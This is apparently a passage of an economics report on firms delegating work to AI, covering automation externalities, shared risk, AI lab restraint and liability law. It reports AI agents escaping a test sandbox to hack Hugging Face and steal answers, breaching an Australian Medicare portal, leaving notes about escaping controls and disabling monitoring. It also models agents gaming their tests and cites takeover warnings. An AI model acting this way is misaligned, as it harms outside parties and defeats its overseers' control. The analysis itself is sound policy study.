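Firms automate this much even if they foresee the lost sales. A firm's sales fall when its rivals automate, whether or not it does the same, so holding back would only forgo the savings. Automation would add about $3,060 to annual profits for each job the firms started with at 35%, but adds only about $810 at 65%. Workers lose too, because more of them are out of a job. If integration were effortless and the lost sales exceeded the savings, every firm would replace all of its workers and end up with lower profits than if none had automated.

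More competition makes this worse. A monopolist would automate only 35% of tasks because it would bear all the lost sales, while firms in a market with very many competitors would automate 70%. Better AI also makes it worse. If AI produces more per task than a worker, each firm hopes to take market share from the others, but they all expand together and nobody gains any. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that customers may still benefit, because the extra output lowers prices.

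The result reverses if automation leads workers to better-paid jobs. They then spend more, but each firm receives only a fraction of the extra sales, so firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this less likely, at least in the short run, because studies of past layoffs found large and lasting earnings losses.

They also check whether the market could correct the problem in other ways. Falling wages make automation less attractive, but they remove the problem entirely only if they fall almost to the cost of the AI. New firms entering the industry spread the lost sales over more competitors, so each bears a smaller share. Owners may spend some of their profits on the industry's products, which helps a little. If they spent half, each of the seven firms would behave as if there were only four, and would automate 61% of its tasks.

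The least convincing assumption is that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products. A laid-off call-centre worker probably buys very little from companies that run call centres. If the figure were 5%, firms would automate 69.5% of tasks instead of the 66.5% that would be best for them jointly, so the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to three. Half is more plausible for the economy as a whole, but an economy-wide fall in spending would give governments and central banks a reason to step in.

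We also lack evidence that firms are already in this trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Layoffs alone do not show that firms are automating too much, because profitable automation causes them too. Falling profits across an industry as its firms replace workers would be better evidence. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet reached the scale this would require, and describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis.

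### Shared risk

A firm that delegates can harm its competitors by raising the risk of a disaster that hits them all, as well as by taking their sales. Suppose 100 banks can each save $5 million a year by delegating to AI, and each bank that does so adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a crash that would cost every bank $1 billion. Delegating raises a bank's own expected loss by only $100,000 a year, so all 100 delegate, even though each one raises the other banks' combined expected loss by $9.9 million a year. Together they raise the yearly chance of a crash by one percentage point, and each bank loses an average of $10 million a year to save $5 million.

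When the crash comes, every bank pays for its own losses, as Knight Capital did. But a bank that had refused to delegate would have suffered almost the same crash, so the risk of a crash gives each bank little reason to hold back. A firm's incentives depend on how much of the loss it could have avoided by acting differently, which may be close to nothing when the risk is shared.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a whole economy with a shared risk of this kind. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, but the views in the paper are the author's own.

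In the model, a firm's owner gives computing capacity to an AI agent but can't enforce how the agent uses it. The agent values both the firm's profit and a score that is worth nothing to the owner. For example, a coding agent might use capacity to pass its tests without producing software that does the job. Pinter calls this diversion. The agent diverts capacity until any further gain in score is worth no more to it than the profit lost.

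Market prices partly limit how much capacity AI agents divert. If agents throughout the economy divert more, less useful capacity is left for workers to use, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful capacity more profitable, which gives an agent that values profit a reason to return to useful work. Unlike the corrections discussed so far, this one doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

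Shared risk weakens the restraint on diversion. Pinter assumes that diversion makes a common loss more likely, perhaps because agents interfere with other firms' systems or because a failure spreads through systems that many firms use. The loss would destroy part of everyone's income but would not affect the agents' scores. As the loss becomes more likely, the expected profit from useful work falls, and pursuing the score becomes more attractive by comparison. Agents then divert more, which makes the loss even more likely.

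If this feedback is strong enough, the same economy can settle in very different states. In one of Pinter's examples, agents may divert about 3% of capacity or about 87%, depending on what they expect other agents to do. A third possibility, at 35%, is unstable. The example shows what could happen under extreme assumptions, since the loss it assumes would destroy 99% of output. The chance of that loss is about 14% in the better state and 99% in the worse one.

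#### Too much AI, or too little

Owners in the model also install too much AI. Each owner anticipates how its own agent will behave but takes wages and the shared risk as given. When all firms expand, wages rise, which weakens the restraint on every agent. The agents then divert more, which makes a shared loss more likely. In another example, the market installs one unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people.

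The wage changes matter only if firms hire workers after their agents have decided how to use the capacity. If firms hire first, that part of the problem disappears, but they still install too much capacity because they ignore the shared risk.

With two industries, companies in one of them can install too little AI. Suppose one industry makes software and the other makes devices that need it. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce, and its price rises. Useful work then becomes more profitable for the agents in the software industry, so they divert less. Device makers don't receive this benefit, so they invest too little in AI.

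In Pinter's numerical example, agents in one industry divert 61% of their capacity and agents in the other divert only 0.25%. A small expansion in the second industry makes people better off. The same is true in 25 of 27 variations of the agents' goals. Total diversion falls in only 14 of those 25, and in the other 11 the gains from more useful production outweigh the added risk. The effect disappears if customers can easily replace one industry's product with the other's.

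All of this depends on AI agents weighing their scores against profits and responding when wages or prices change, which is the model's weakest assumption. An agent that cared only about its score would not respond to prices. Pinter cites evidence that agents game their tests, but it is unknown whether they do so less when useful work becomes more profitable. Pinter suggests measuring this in future work.

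Pinter also had no measurements of how much capacity agents divert or how likely a common loss is, so Pinter asked four AI models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each gave three assessments of an imaginary group of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central estimates imply that agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3%. Shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. Under these estimates, the economy has only one possible outcome, and little capacity is wasted "for now", as Pinter puts it.

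These results mostly reflect the AI models' estimates. The models estimated that agents would divert little without any shared risk, and the calculation added a little more. Their guesses are no substitute for data, and they were judging systems much like themselves. Their less favourable scenarios were far worse, with a yearly chance of a common loss of 68% in one case and 83% in another. Even the central estimates are less reassuring than the low diversion suggests, because the loss they describe would destroy 10–20% of people's income.

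### Banks that rely on the same models

Officials have paid particular attention to shared risk in finance, where one firm's forced sales can lower the value of what others own. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, published an assessment of AI in April 2025. It warned that many banks and insurers using models with the same weakness could all misjudge the same risk and misprice their lending. It also warned that similar trading systems could take similar positions and sell together in a crisis, worsening price falls.

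This is a reason for concern, but it does not show how large the danger is. Choi and colleagues assume that firms' risks are correlated and do not measure how often banks' systems would fail together. Two banks with the same supplier would not necessarily fail together either, because they can give the same model different data, instructions and limits on its actions.

Using different suppliers may offer less protection than it seems to. Choi and colleagues cite 2022 work by Bommasani and others reporting that developers had adapted most leading language systems from a few underlying models, so nearly all of them might inherit the same faults. Two banks could therefore have similar blind spots without knowing that their systems had a common origin. Pinter leaves the effect of weaknesses that AI providers share to future research.

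A shared failure would also weaken the other forces that make banks careful. Customers would have no safer bank to move to, and a government that would let one bank fail may feel it has to rescue ten that fail together.

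## Who pays when an AI developer's error harms outsiders?

In June and July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computer systems of two organizations uninvolved in the agents' work. OpenAI was using the agents for its own research, so no customer had bought a faulty product. If competition punishes only errors that harm a firm or its trading partners, most of the pressure on OpenAI should have come from governments and courts, and so far it has. But both break-ins did little lasting damage, so they are a weak test of who pays for such errors.

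### Two break-ins

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July, the company reported that an autonomous AI system had entered part of its infrastructure and accessed some internal datasets and several credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Hugging Face did not know whose AI was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was a group of OpenAI's own models.

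OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It gave them hacking problems in an isolated environment, without some of the safeguards it applies to its products, to measure the most they could do. The models got out of the test environment and onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and took them from its database. OpenAI had asked them only to solve the problems, but because nobody approved each step, it had in practice delegated far more than it meant to.

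Hugging Face's security team and its AI tools detected the intrusion. OpenAI's security staff also noticed unusual activity, but by the time the two companies spoke, Hugging Face was already containing and investigating the attack. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and told the police.

Other companies' AI safeguards made this work harder. Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but commercial models with full safeguards blocked its requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker planning one. Hugging Face instead used a freely downloadable model on its own computers. The OpenAI models that carried out the attack had been running with similar safeguards reduced.

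The second break-in happened earlier but came to light later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

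Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it when reviewing the records of what it called "billions" of training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the message the next day. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

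| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI delegated | Solving problems in a hacking test | Researching medical spending |
| Who was harmed | Hugging Face and the owners of four accounts on other services | Services Australia |
| Who detected the breach | Hugging Face, with OpenAI noticing separately | OpenAI |
| Time before the victim knew | A few days | 12 weeks |
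| Time before the public knew OpenAI was responsible | Roughly 10 days | 14 weeks |
| Who paid for the response | Hugging Face for its own repairs, OpenAI for its own investigation | Australian taxpayers for the government's response, OpenAI for its own review |

Neither company's account of the Hugging Face break-in mentions compensation. OpenAI did help with the investigation and gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defence. In Australia, Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to check the weakness, and the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. It is not clear whether OpenAI has offered to pay for any of this.

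Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

### Was the delegation premature?

Hacking tests benefit people outside the company that runs them. Defenders need to know what the best models can do before criminals get similar ones, and a test that kept every safeguard on would make the models seem safer than they are. The useful comparison is therefore between running the test in July and running it later behind stronger barriers.

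After the break-in, OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". It could presumably have done so earlier with a similar slowdown, so before July it was doing faster research at a higher risk to others. That looks like premature delegation, although OpenAI may not have known how high the risk was. OpenAI called the break-in unprecedented, but California's attorney general, who later sued, called it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

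This disagreement affects which remedy would work. If OpenAI knew the risk and ignored it because others would bear most of the harm, making it pay more would have made it more careful. If it underestimated the risk, having to pay more might have changed little. Knight Capital, for example, faced ruin from its own errors and still did not check its eighth server.

The Medicare case is harder to defend, because a task like researching medical spending doesn't require an agent that can break into government websites. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI said the breach occurred while it was training an internal model without the safeguards its public products have. The company presumably hadn't expected such a task to need them.

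### What the break-ins cost OpenAI

American states began to act within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. On 3 August, 15 Republican attorneys general told the company to preserve its records of the break-in (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). The records included notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls, according to Stan (2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Keeping records costs the company little, but it makes a later lawsuit easier to win. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company on 24 August (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*).

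The first lawsuit came from a public interest law group that had not suffered the harm itself. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*).

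California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

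Bonta's case resembles the argument about externalized harm. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argued that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. But the demands Boone describes would not repay Hugging Face. In the condition for delegating, they would reduce b, what OpenAI gains from taking risks, without necessarily raising s, the share of the harm it pays. Reducing b could still deter a firm, provided a court can work out which profits came from the risky practices. This would be difficult for an internal test that OpenAI never sold.

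The consequences for OpenAI in Australia were mostly political. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese rebuked the company in September and said an inquiry would examine whether it could face criminal charges, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). On 29 September, OpenAI publicly apologised for the breach and its response to it. Albanese then described the company as constructive and open. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee and set out new internal safety measures, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

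Information Age reports that the breach also strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Such a law would presumably bind OpenAI's competitors too, so they may pay for part of OpenAI's mistake. This gives developers some reason to care about each other's accidents, but it also means the developer at fault pays only part of the cost of the new rules.

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have announced a fine or settlement over either break-in. The cases are recent, and both lawsuits could take years, so a large payment may still come.

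It is unclear whether OpenAI lost customers or revenue. Businesses had some reason to worry, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, was already public. But they could also reason that OpenAI had tested it with weaker safeguards than customers get. And a customer may not mind much if an agent goes to extreme lengths to finish a task, as long as any damage is to someone else's computers.

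Even Hugging Face had reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in either lawsuit. A company that works with the leading developers may prefer their help to a long court case, which leaves governments and people with no ties to those developers to sue.

### Did competition do any of the correcting?

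OpenAI had announced the stricter research controls by 21 July, before the states sent their letter. Within another week it had deactivated the unreleased model that took part in the attack. It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what had happened.

This does not prove that OpenAI acted out of concern for outsiders. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the police and the public, so OpenAI could expect an investigation whether or not it admitted responsibility. It also had a commercial reason to fix the problem, because a test doesn't measure a model's ability if the model steals the answers. Stopping that kind of cheating also protects the company whose database the model might otherwise break into, but that is a side effect.

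Governments imposed most of the later consequences. The press made them more severe, for instance when ABC News obtained OpenAI's email to Services Australia, but journalists discovered neither breach. There is little evidence that competition contributed. No rival visibly won business by keeping its agents out of other people's systems. Several developers had had similar incidents, so customers who cared would not have known which developer to switch to.

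Competitors may still have learned from the Hugging Face break-in, even though the harm fell mainly on an outsider. Amodei urged every leading AI company to act as if the break-in had happened to them. Competitors could learn from it because OpenAI was open about what happened. If OpenAI had said nothing, Anthropic would have known only that an unknown AI had attacked Hugging Face.

After the Medicare breach, the apology, the hearing and the prime minister's anger all followed from OpenAI's own search of its records. A developer that never searched would probably have faced none of these. Harsh punishment for accidents that a company reports itself could therefore discourage other companies from looking. Punishing slow disclosure avoids some of that problem, and OpenAI did get some criticism for waiting four weeks between documenting the breach and sending the email. But that punishment would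 not apply to a company that never found its breach.

The corrections since July have also been incomplete. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, and California cites that report in its lawsuit, according to Boone. More reports can mean that a company is looking harder, so OpenAI's precautions may still have made a difference.

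OpenAI may already have paid more than its victims lost. Amodei called the economic damage from the Hugging Face break-in minimal, and reviewing billions of runs and fighting two lawsuits must be expensive. Counting only the harm actually done, the internalized share could be above 1, as it was for Knight Capital.

But expected harm includes what could have happened. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Apologies and hearings burden a company about equally whether the harm is $1 million or $100 billion. If these are a developer's main penalties, it will bear a smaller share of the harm as its systems become more dangerous.

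### Handing AI research to AI

The largest decisions that developers delegate to AI may be inside their own laboratories. AI agents already write code and run experiments that help build the next generation of models. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when the improved models go on to build better ones. An error here could spread far, because a model with a hidden fault might pass it on to its successor or weaken the tests that would have caught it.

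METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has tried to estimate how much this speeds up progress. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR thinks Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues, at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

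If a faulty system escaped human control, the harm could reach everyone. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned in November that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Many researchers consider this far too pessimistic, but the incentives are a problem even if the risk is much lower.

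Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and a disaster would destroy $100 trillion of wealth, including the whole company. Four developers delegate their research to AI, and each adds 0.25 percentage points to the yearly chance of disaster.

| | Expected yearly loss from one developer's delegation |
|---|---|
| To the developer itself | $2.5 billion |
| To everyone else | $247.5 billion |

In this invented example, one of four AI developers bears 1% of the harm it risks. If faster research is worth $10 billion a year to it, it will delegate the work to AI, even though the total expected loss is $250 billion. If it holds back, it still faces three-quarters of the danger, because its three rivals carry on. The figures leave out the possible benefits of faster research to other people, such as new medicines. Those benefits would have to be worth at least $240 billion a year to justify the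 risk. The figures also leave out the lives of the company's leaders, who may value them more than any bonus.

#### Does the developer know the risk?

A developer can weigh this risk only if it can measure it. In an August report, Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. METR assessed that argument in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

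METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If the risk is low only because the models have limited ability, the reassurance will no longer hold as they improve, and the models are helping to speed up that improvement.

Anthropic let METR see some examples that it had withheld from the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring of its AI was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Investors, customers and job applicants see only the public evidence, so they cannot reward a developer for better monitoring or punish it for worse.

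### What does a voluntary delay show?

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

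Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making AI more capable. The wait limits delegation directly, because it gives staff time to find faults in the model before it helps build the next one.

One reading is that developers bear some of the risk and act on it. Anthropic gave up time without a court order or disaster forcing it to, which is hard to explain if it expected others to bear all the harm.

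However, part of the restraint may protect Anthropic more than it protects outsiders. Model weights are among a company's most valuable assets, and a thief could use them to sell the same service without paying to develop it, so better security prevents a harm that Anthropic would largely bear itself. Better alignment also makes a product more useful to customers. For these reasons, a developer might choose a six-week delay even if it paid for only a small share of the harm to the public.

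In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition can make developers careful through a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to attract staff. When recruits say they joined Anthropic because of a certain practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates do this. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

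This would be market pressure on behalf of outsiders, like the pressure Google's engineers applied over Project Maven. It is plausible because good AI researchers are scarce. But the evidence comes from Amodei, whose company benefits most from the claim, and recruits can respond only to practices they can see. He does not think the pressure is enough. He writes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". In the same essay, he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying.

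Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to the newsletter post *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026). Perhaps investors thought caution would protect the company's reputation, or that the delay would cost very little. One morning's trading can't show which explanation is right, especially as the price had been below $83 the week before and had recovered to about $91 before the rise.

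### One firm's restraint

The delay may help Anthropic's security but do little to protect the world. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group suspects its model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate is low at least partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company can keep improving its methods and apply them when training begins. Because the estimate depends on what Anthropic paused as well as who joined the pause, it doesn't prove that restraint is useless when rivals keep racing.

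Longer waits for new models would have more effect. Lifland estimates that if developers kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. Lifland's estimate for a wait of 60 to 90 days is a delay of about two months, on the generous assumption that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay until superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated a delay of 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. Research slows only a little while a new model is held back, because the previous one is nearly as good and remains available.

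Both sets of numbers come from the same group's model, so neither is independent evidence for the other. They also measure only delay. Two weeks of testing might reveal a dangerous fault in a particular model, which would matter far more than the time added to a forecast. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, still finds the offer hopelessly small. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach the dangerous stage. Even if all research stopped during every wait, six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks.

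Critics also doubt that Anthropic should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A leader has less to lose from a slowdown that binds everyone, because its rivals have less chance to overtake it. Anthropic therefore has a selfish reason to want a joint slowdown, although it could still be good for everyone else.

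#### Limits that the labs agree on

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

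An agreement that every lab kept would address the weakness of acting alone by removing each lab's reason to race. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed such agreements, which suggests that their leaders think they share some of the danger. But proposing a limit for everyone is easier than accepting one alone, so OpenAI's suggestion is weaker evidence of willingness to make sacrifices than Anthropic's delay.

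The labs would also have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Further training can often make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions of text, so the model could become more dangerous while staying within the limit. If the labs can't check each other's numbers, each will worry that the others are cheating. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, partly so that others can verify the company's promises.

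Amodei expects some forms of coordination to be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, since such agreements usually raise prices. An agreement among American companies also would not bind Chinese companies, and Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. He rejects a full pause partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

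Lifland and the AI Futures Project draw the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. They think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States could sustain on its own, so they want developers to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. But they agree with Amodei that governments should be able to block dangerous training and internal use of AI. They expect officials to make contested and sometimes poor decisions, but prefer that to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

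## Can liability and insurance put the harm back on the delegator?

OpenAI's two break-ins have led to lawsuits but apparently not to any court-ordered compensation. Damages are the most direct way to raise the internalized share, s, because they don't rely on customers or staff caring about strangers. In the earlier example, the firm delegates when it bears 20% of a $1 billion harm, because a 1% yearly chance of error has an expected cost of $2 million a year and the AI saves it $5 million. If a court would also make it pay the other $800 million to the victims, the expected cost rises to $10 million, and the firm waits until it can at least halve the risk.

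### Paying for carelessness or paying for harm

Courts mostly choose between negligence, which makes a firm pay for the harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability, which makes it pay no matter how careful it was.

Air Canada lost a small negligence case in February 2024. Its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages.

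The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for a firm that takes care. Suppose a safety check costing $1 million a year would cut the yearly chance of disaster in the example from 1% to 0.8%. The check prevents $2 million of expected harm, so a court would probably consider a firm careless if it skipped the check. Under negligence, a firm that runs the check has met its duty of care and isn't liable. It keeps $4 million a year while other people bear an expected $8 million of harm. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for that expected harm itself, so it would wait to delegate.

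Economists conclude that negligence law controls how carefully a firm acts but not whether it acts. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, disputes that this limit applies to AI. A court could find that releasing a risky system was itself careless, even if no further precaution existed. Judges don't ask whether a drive to the shops justified the danger to pedestrians, because society accepts driving, but there is no such custom for releasing an AI system that might do serious harm. Courts that took this view could hold a firm liable for delegating too early, but they would have to compare the gain from delegating with the expected harm, which the firm itself may not know.

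### How much checking does liability buy?

Firms also decide how much of their AI's work to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a firm that chooses a checking budget, B, to make this sum as small as possible:

C(B) + ℓ · (1 − τ) · (1 − v(B)) · L

C(B) is the cost of checking, and the rest is what the firm expects to pay for errors it misses. L is the amount of work the AI agents do, 1 − τ is the fraction that goes against what people wanted, 1 − v(B) is the fraction the firm leaves unchecked, and ℓ is what the firm pays for each piece of work that is both bad and unchecked. The firm increases its budget until another dollar of checking saves only a dollar of liability. As ℓ approaches zero, so does the expected liability, and spending on checking falls to the lowest level possible.

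An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. An insurer's agents handle a million claims a year and get 2% of them badly wrong. Each error does $800 of harm, for a total of $16 million a year. Checking half of the claims costs $1 million, checking two-thirds costs $2 million, and checking three-quarters costs $3 million. Checking a claim always catches any error in it.

| Share of the harm the insurer pays | Best checking budget | Claims checked | Harm from unchecked errors |
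|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3 million | 75% | $4 million |
| 25% | $1 million | 50% | $8 million |
| 6% or less | None | None | $16 million |

Checking stops here while the insurer is still paying for some of the harm, so a small amount of liability may achieve nothing.

In the model, the budget rises with liability and with how much work the agents do, and falls as the agents become better aligned with what people want. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect companies to hire expert reviewers in healthcare, finance and defence, where failures are expensive for the company, and to do without them where harm is spread thinly or enforcement is weak. They also point out that one firm's checking produces tools and safety knowledge that help other firms, but the firm pays for all of the checking and receives little of this wider benefit.

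Liability could also encourage the wrong kind of checking. Having one AI system check another is cheap, but if both miss the same errors, the firm will record more work as checked without catching those errors. It will learn that its checks are poor only if the missed errors lead to claims. The paper only sketches this part of its model and doesn't measure ℓ, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

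### Should liability come first?

Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on tort law, which lets people sue for harm done to them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung saw it mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrived. Weil (2024) replied to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Weil prefers strict liability because developers know more about their systems than regulators do. A regulator can require established precautions, but a developer that expects to pay for every harm has a reason to invent new ones. Weil also thinks strict liability is easier for courts because they don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field.

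Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability ignores benefits to other people. An AI tutor might teach programming so well that one pupil becomes a hacker. Few would want the developer to pay for the pupil's thefts, but a general rule of strict liability would require it. Fear of such claims could make developers withhold useful features from everyone. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm that pays for all the harm but keeps only part of the benefit may wait too long, which is a similar reason for caution.

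Weil would deal with this by subsidising beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer treats a particular request. The developer would still block code that might be misused, because doing so avoids the liability without losing the subsidy.

This objection is strongest when a user misuses a tool. In premature delegation, the AI system usually makes the error itself, and the two proposals then differ less. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction, such as an AI agent doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A court might go further and make the developer prove that it took care. Careful developers could still avoid paying damages, but victims would not need an expert to explain what went wrong inside the model.

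American courts seem more likely to rely on negligence than on the strict liability Weil favours. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Weil doesn't expect judges to adopt strict liability quickly either, and wants legislatures to do it.

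### When the firm cannot pay

A damages award deters a firm only up to what it can lose. Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If the firm in the example has $300 million of assets and no insurance, a $1 billion award costs it $300 million. Its expected cost is then $3 million a year instead of $10 million, which is less than the $5 million it gains by delegating, so it delegates.

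Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability in this situation, because a firm can protect all of its assets by taking enough care. In one of the article's examples, a developer with $5 billion of assets could cause a $200 billion disaster and must choose between three safety programmes.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the developer under strict liability |
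|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Under negligence, the developer's choice depends on which programme the court requires. If the court requires the advanced programme, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the expected cost of $60 million with the basic one. If it requires the comprehensive programme, compliance costs $200 million, so the developer does better keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to encourage both of the stronger programmes, but these figures support that only for the advanced one.

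The threat of bankruptcy can even make a firm more reckless. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer facing a claim it can't pay may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it has little left to lose.

#### Charging more for smaller harms

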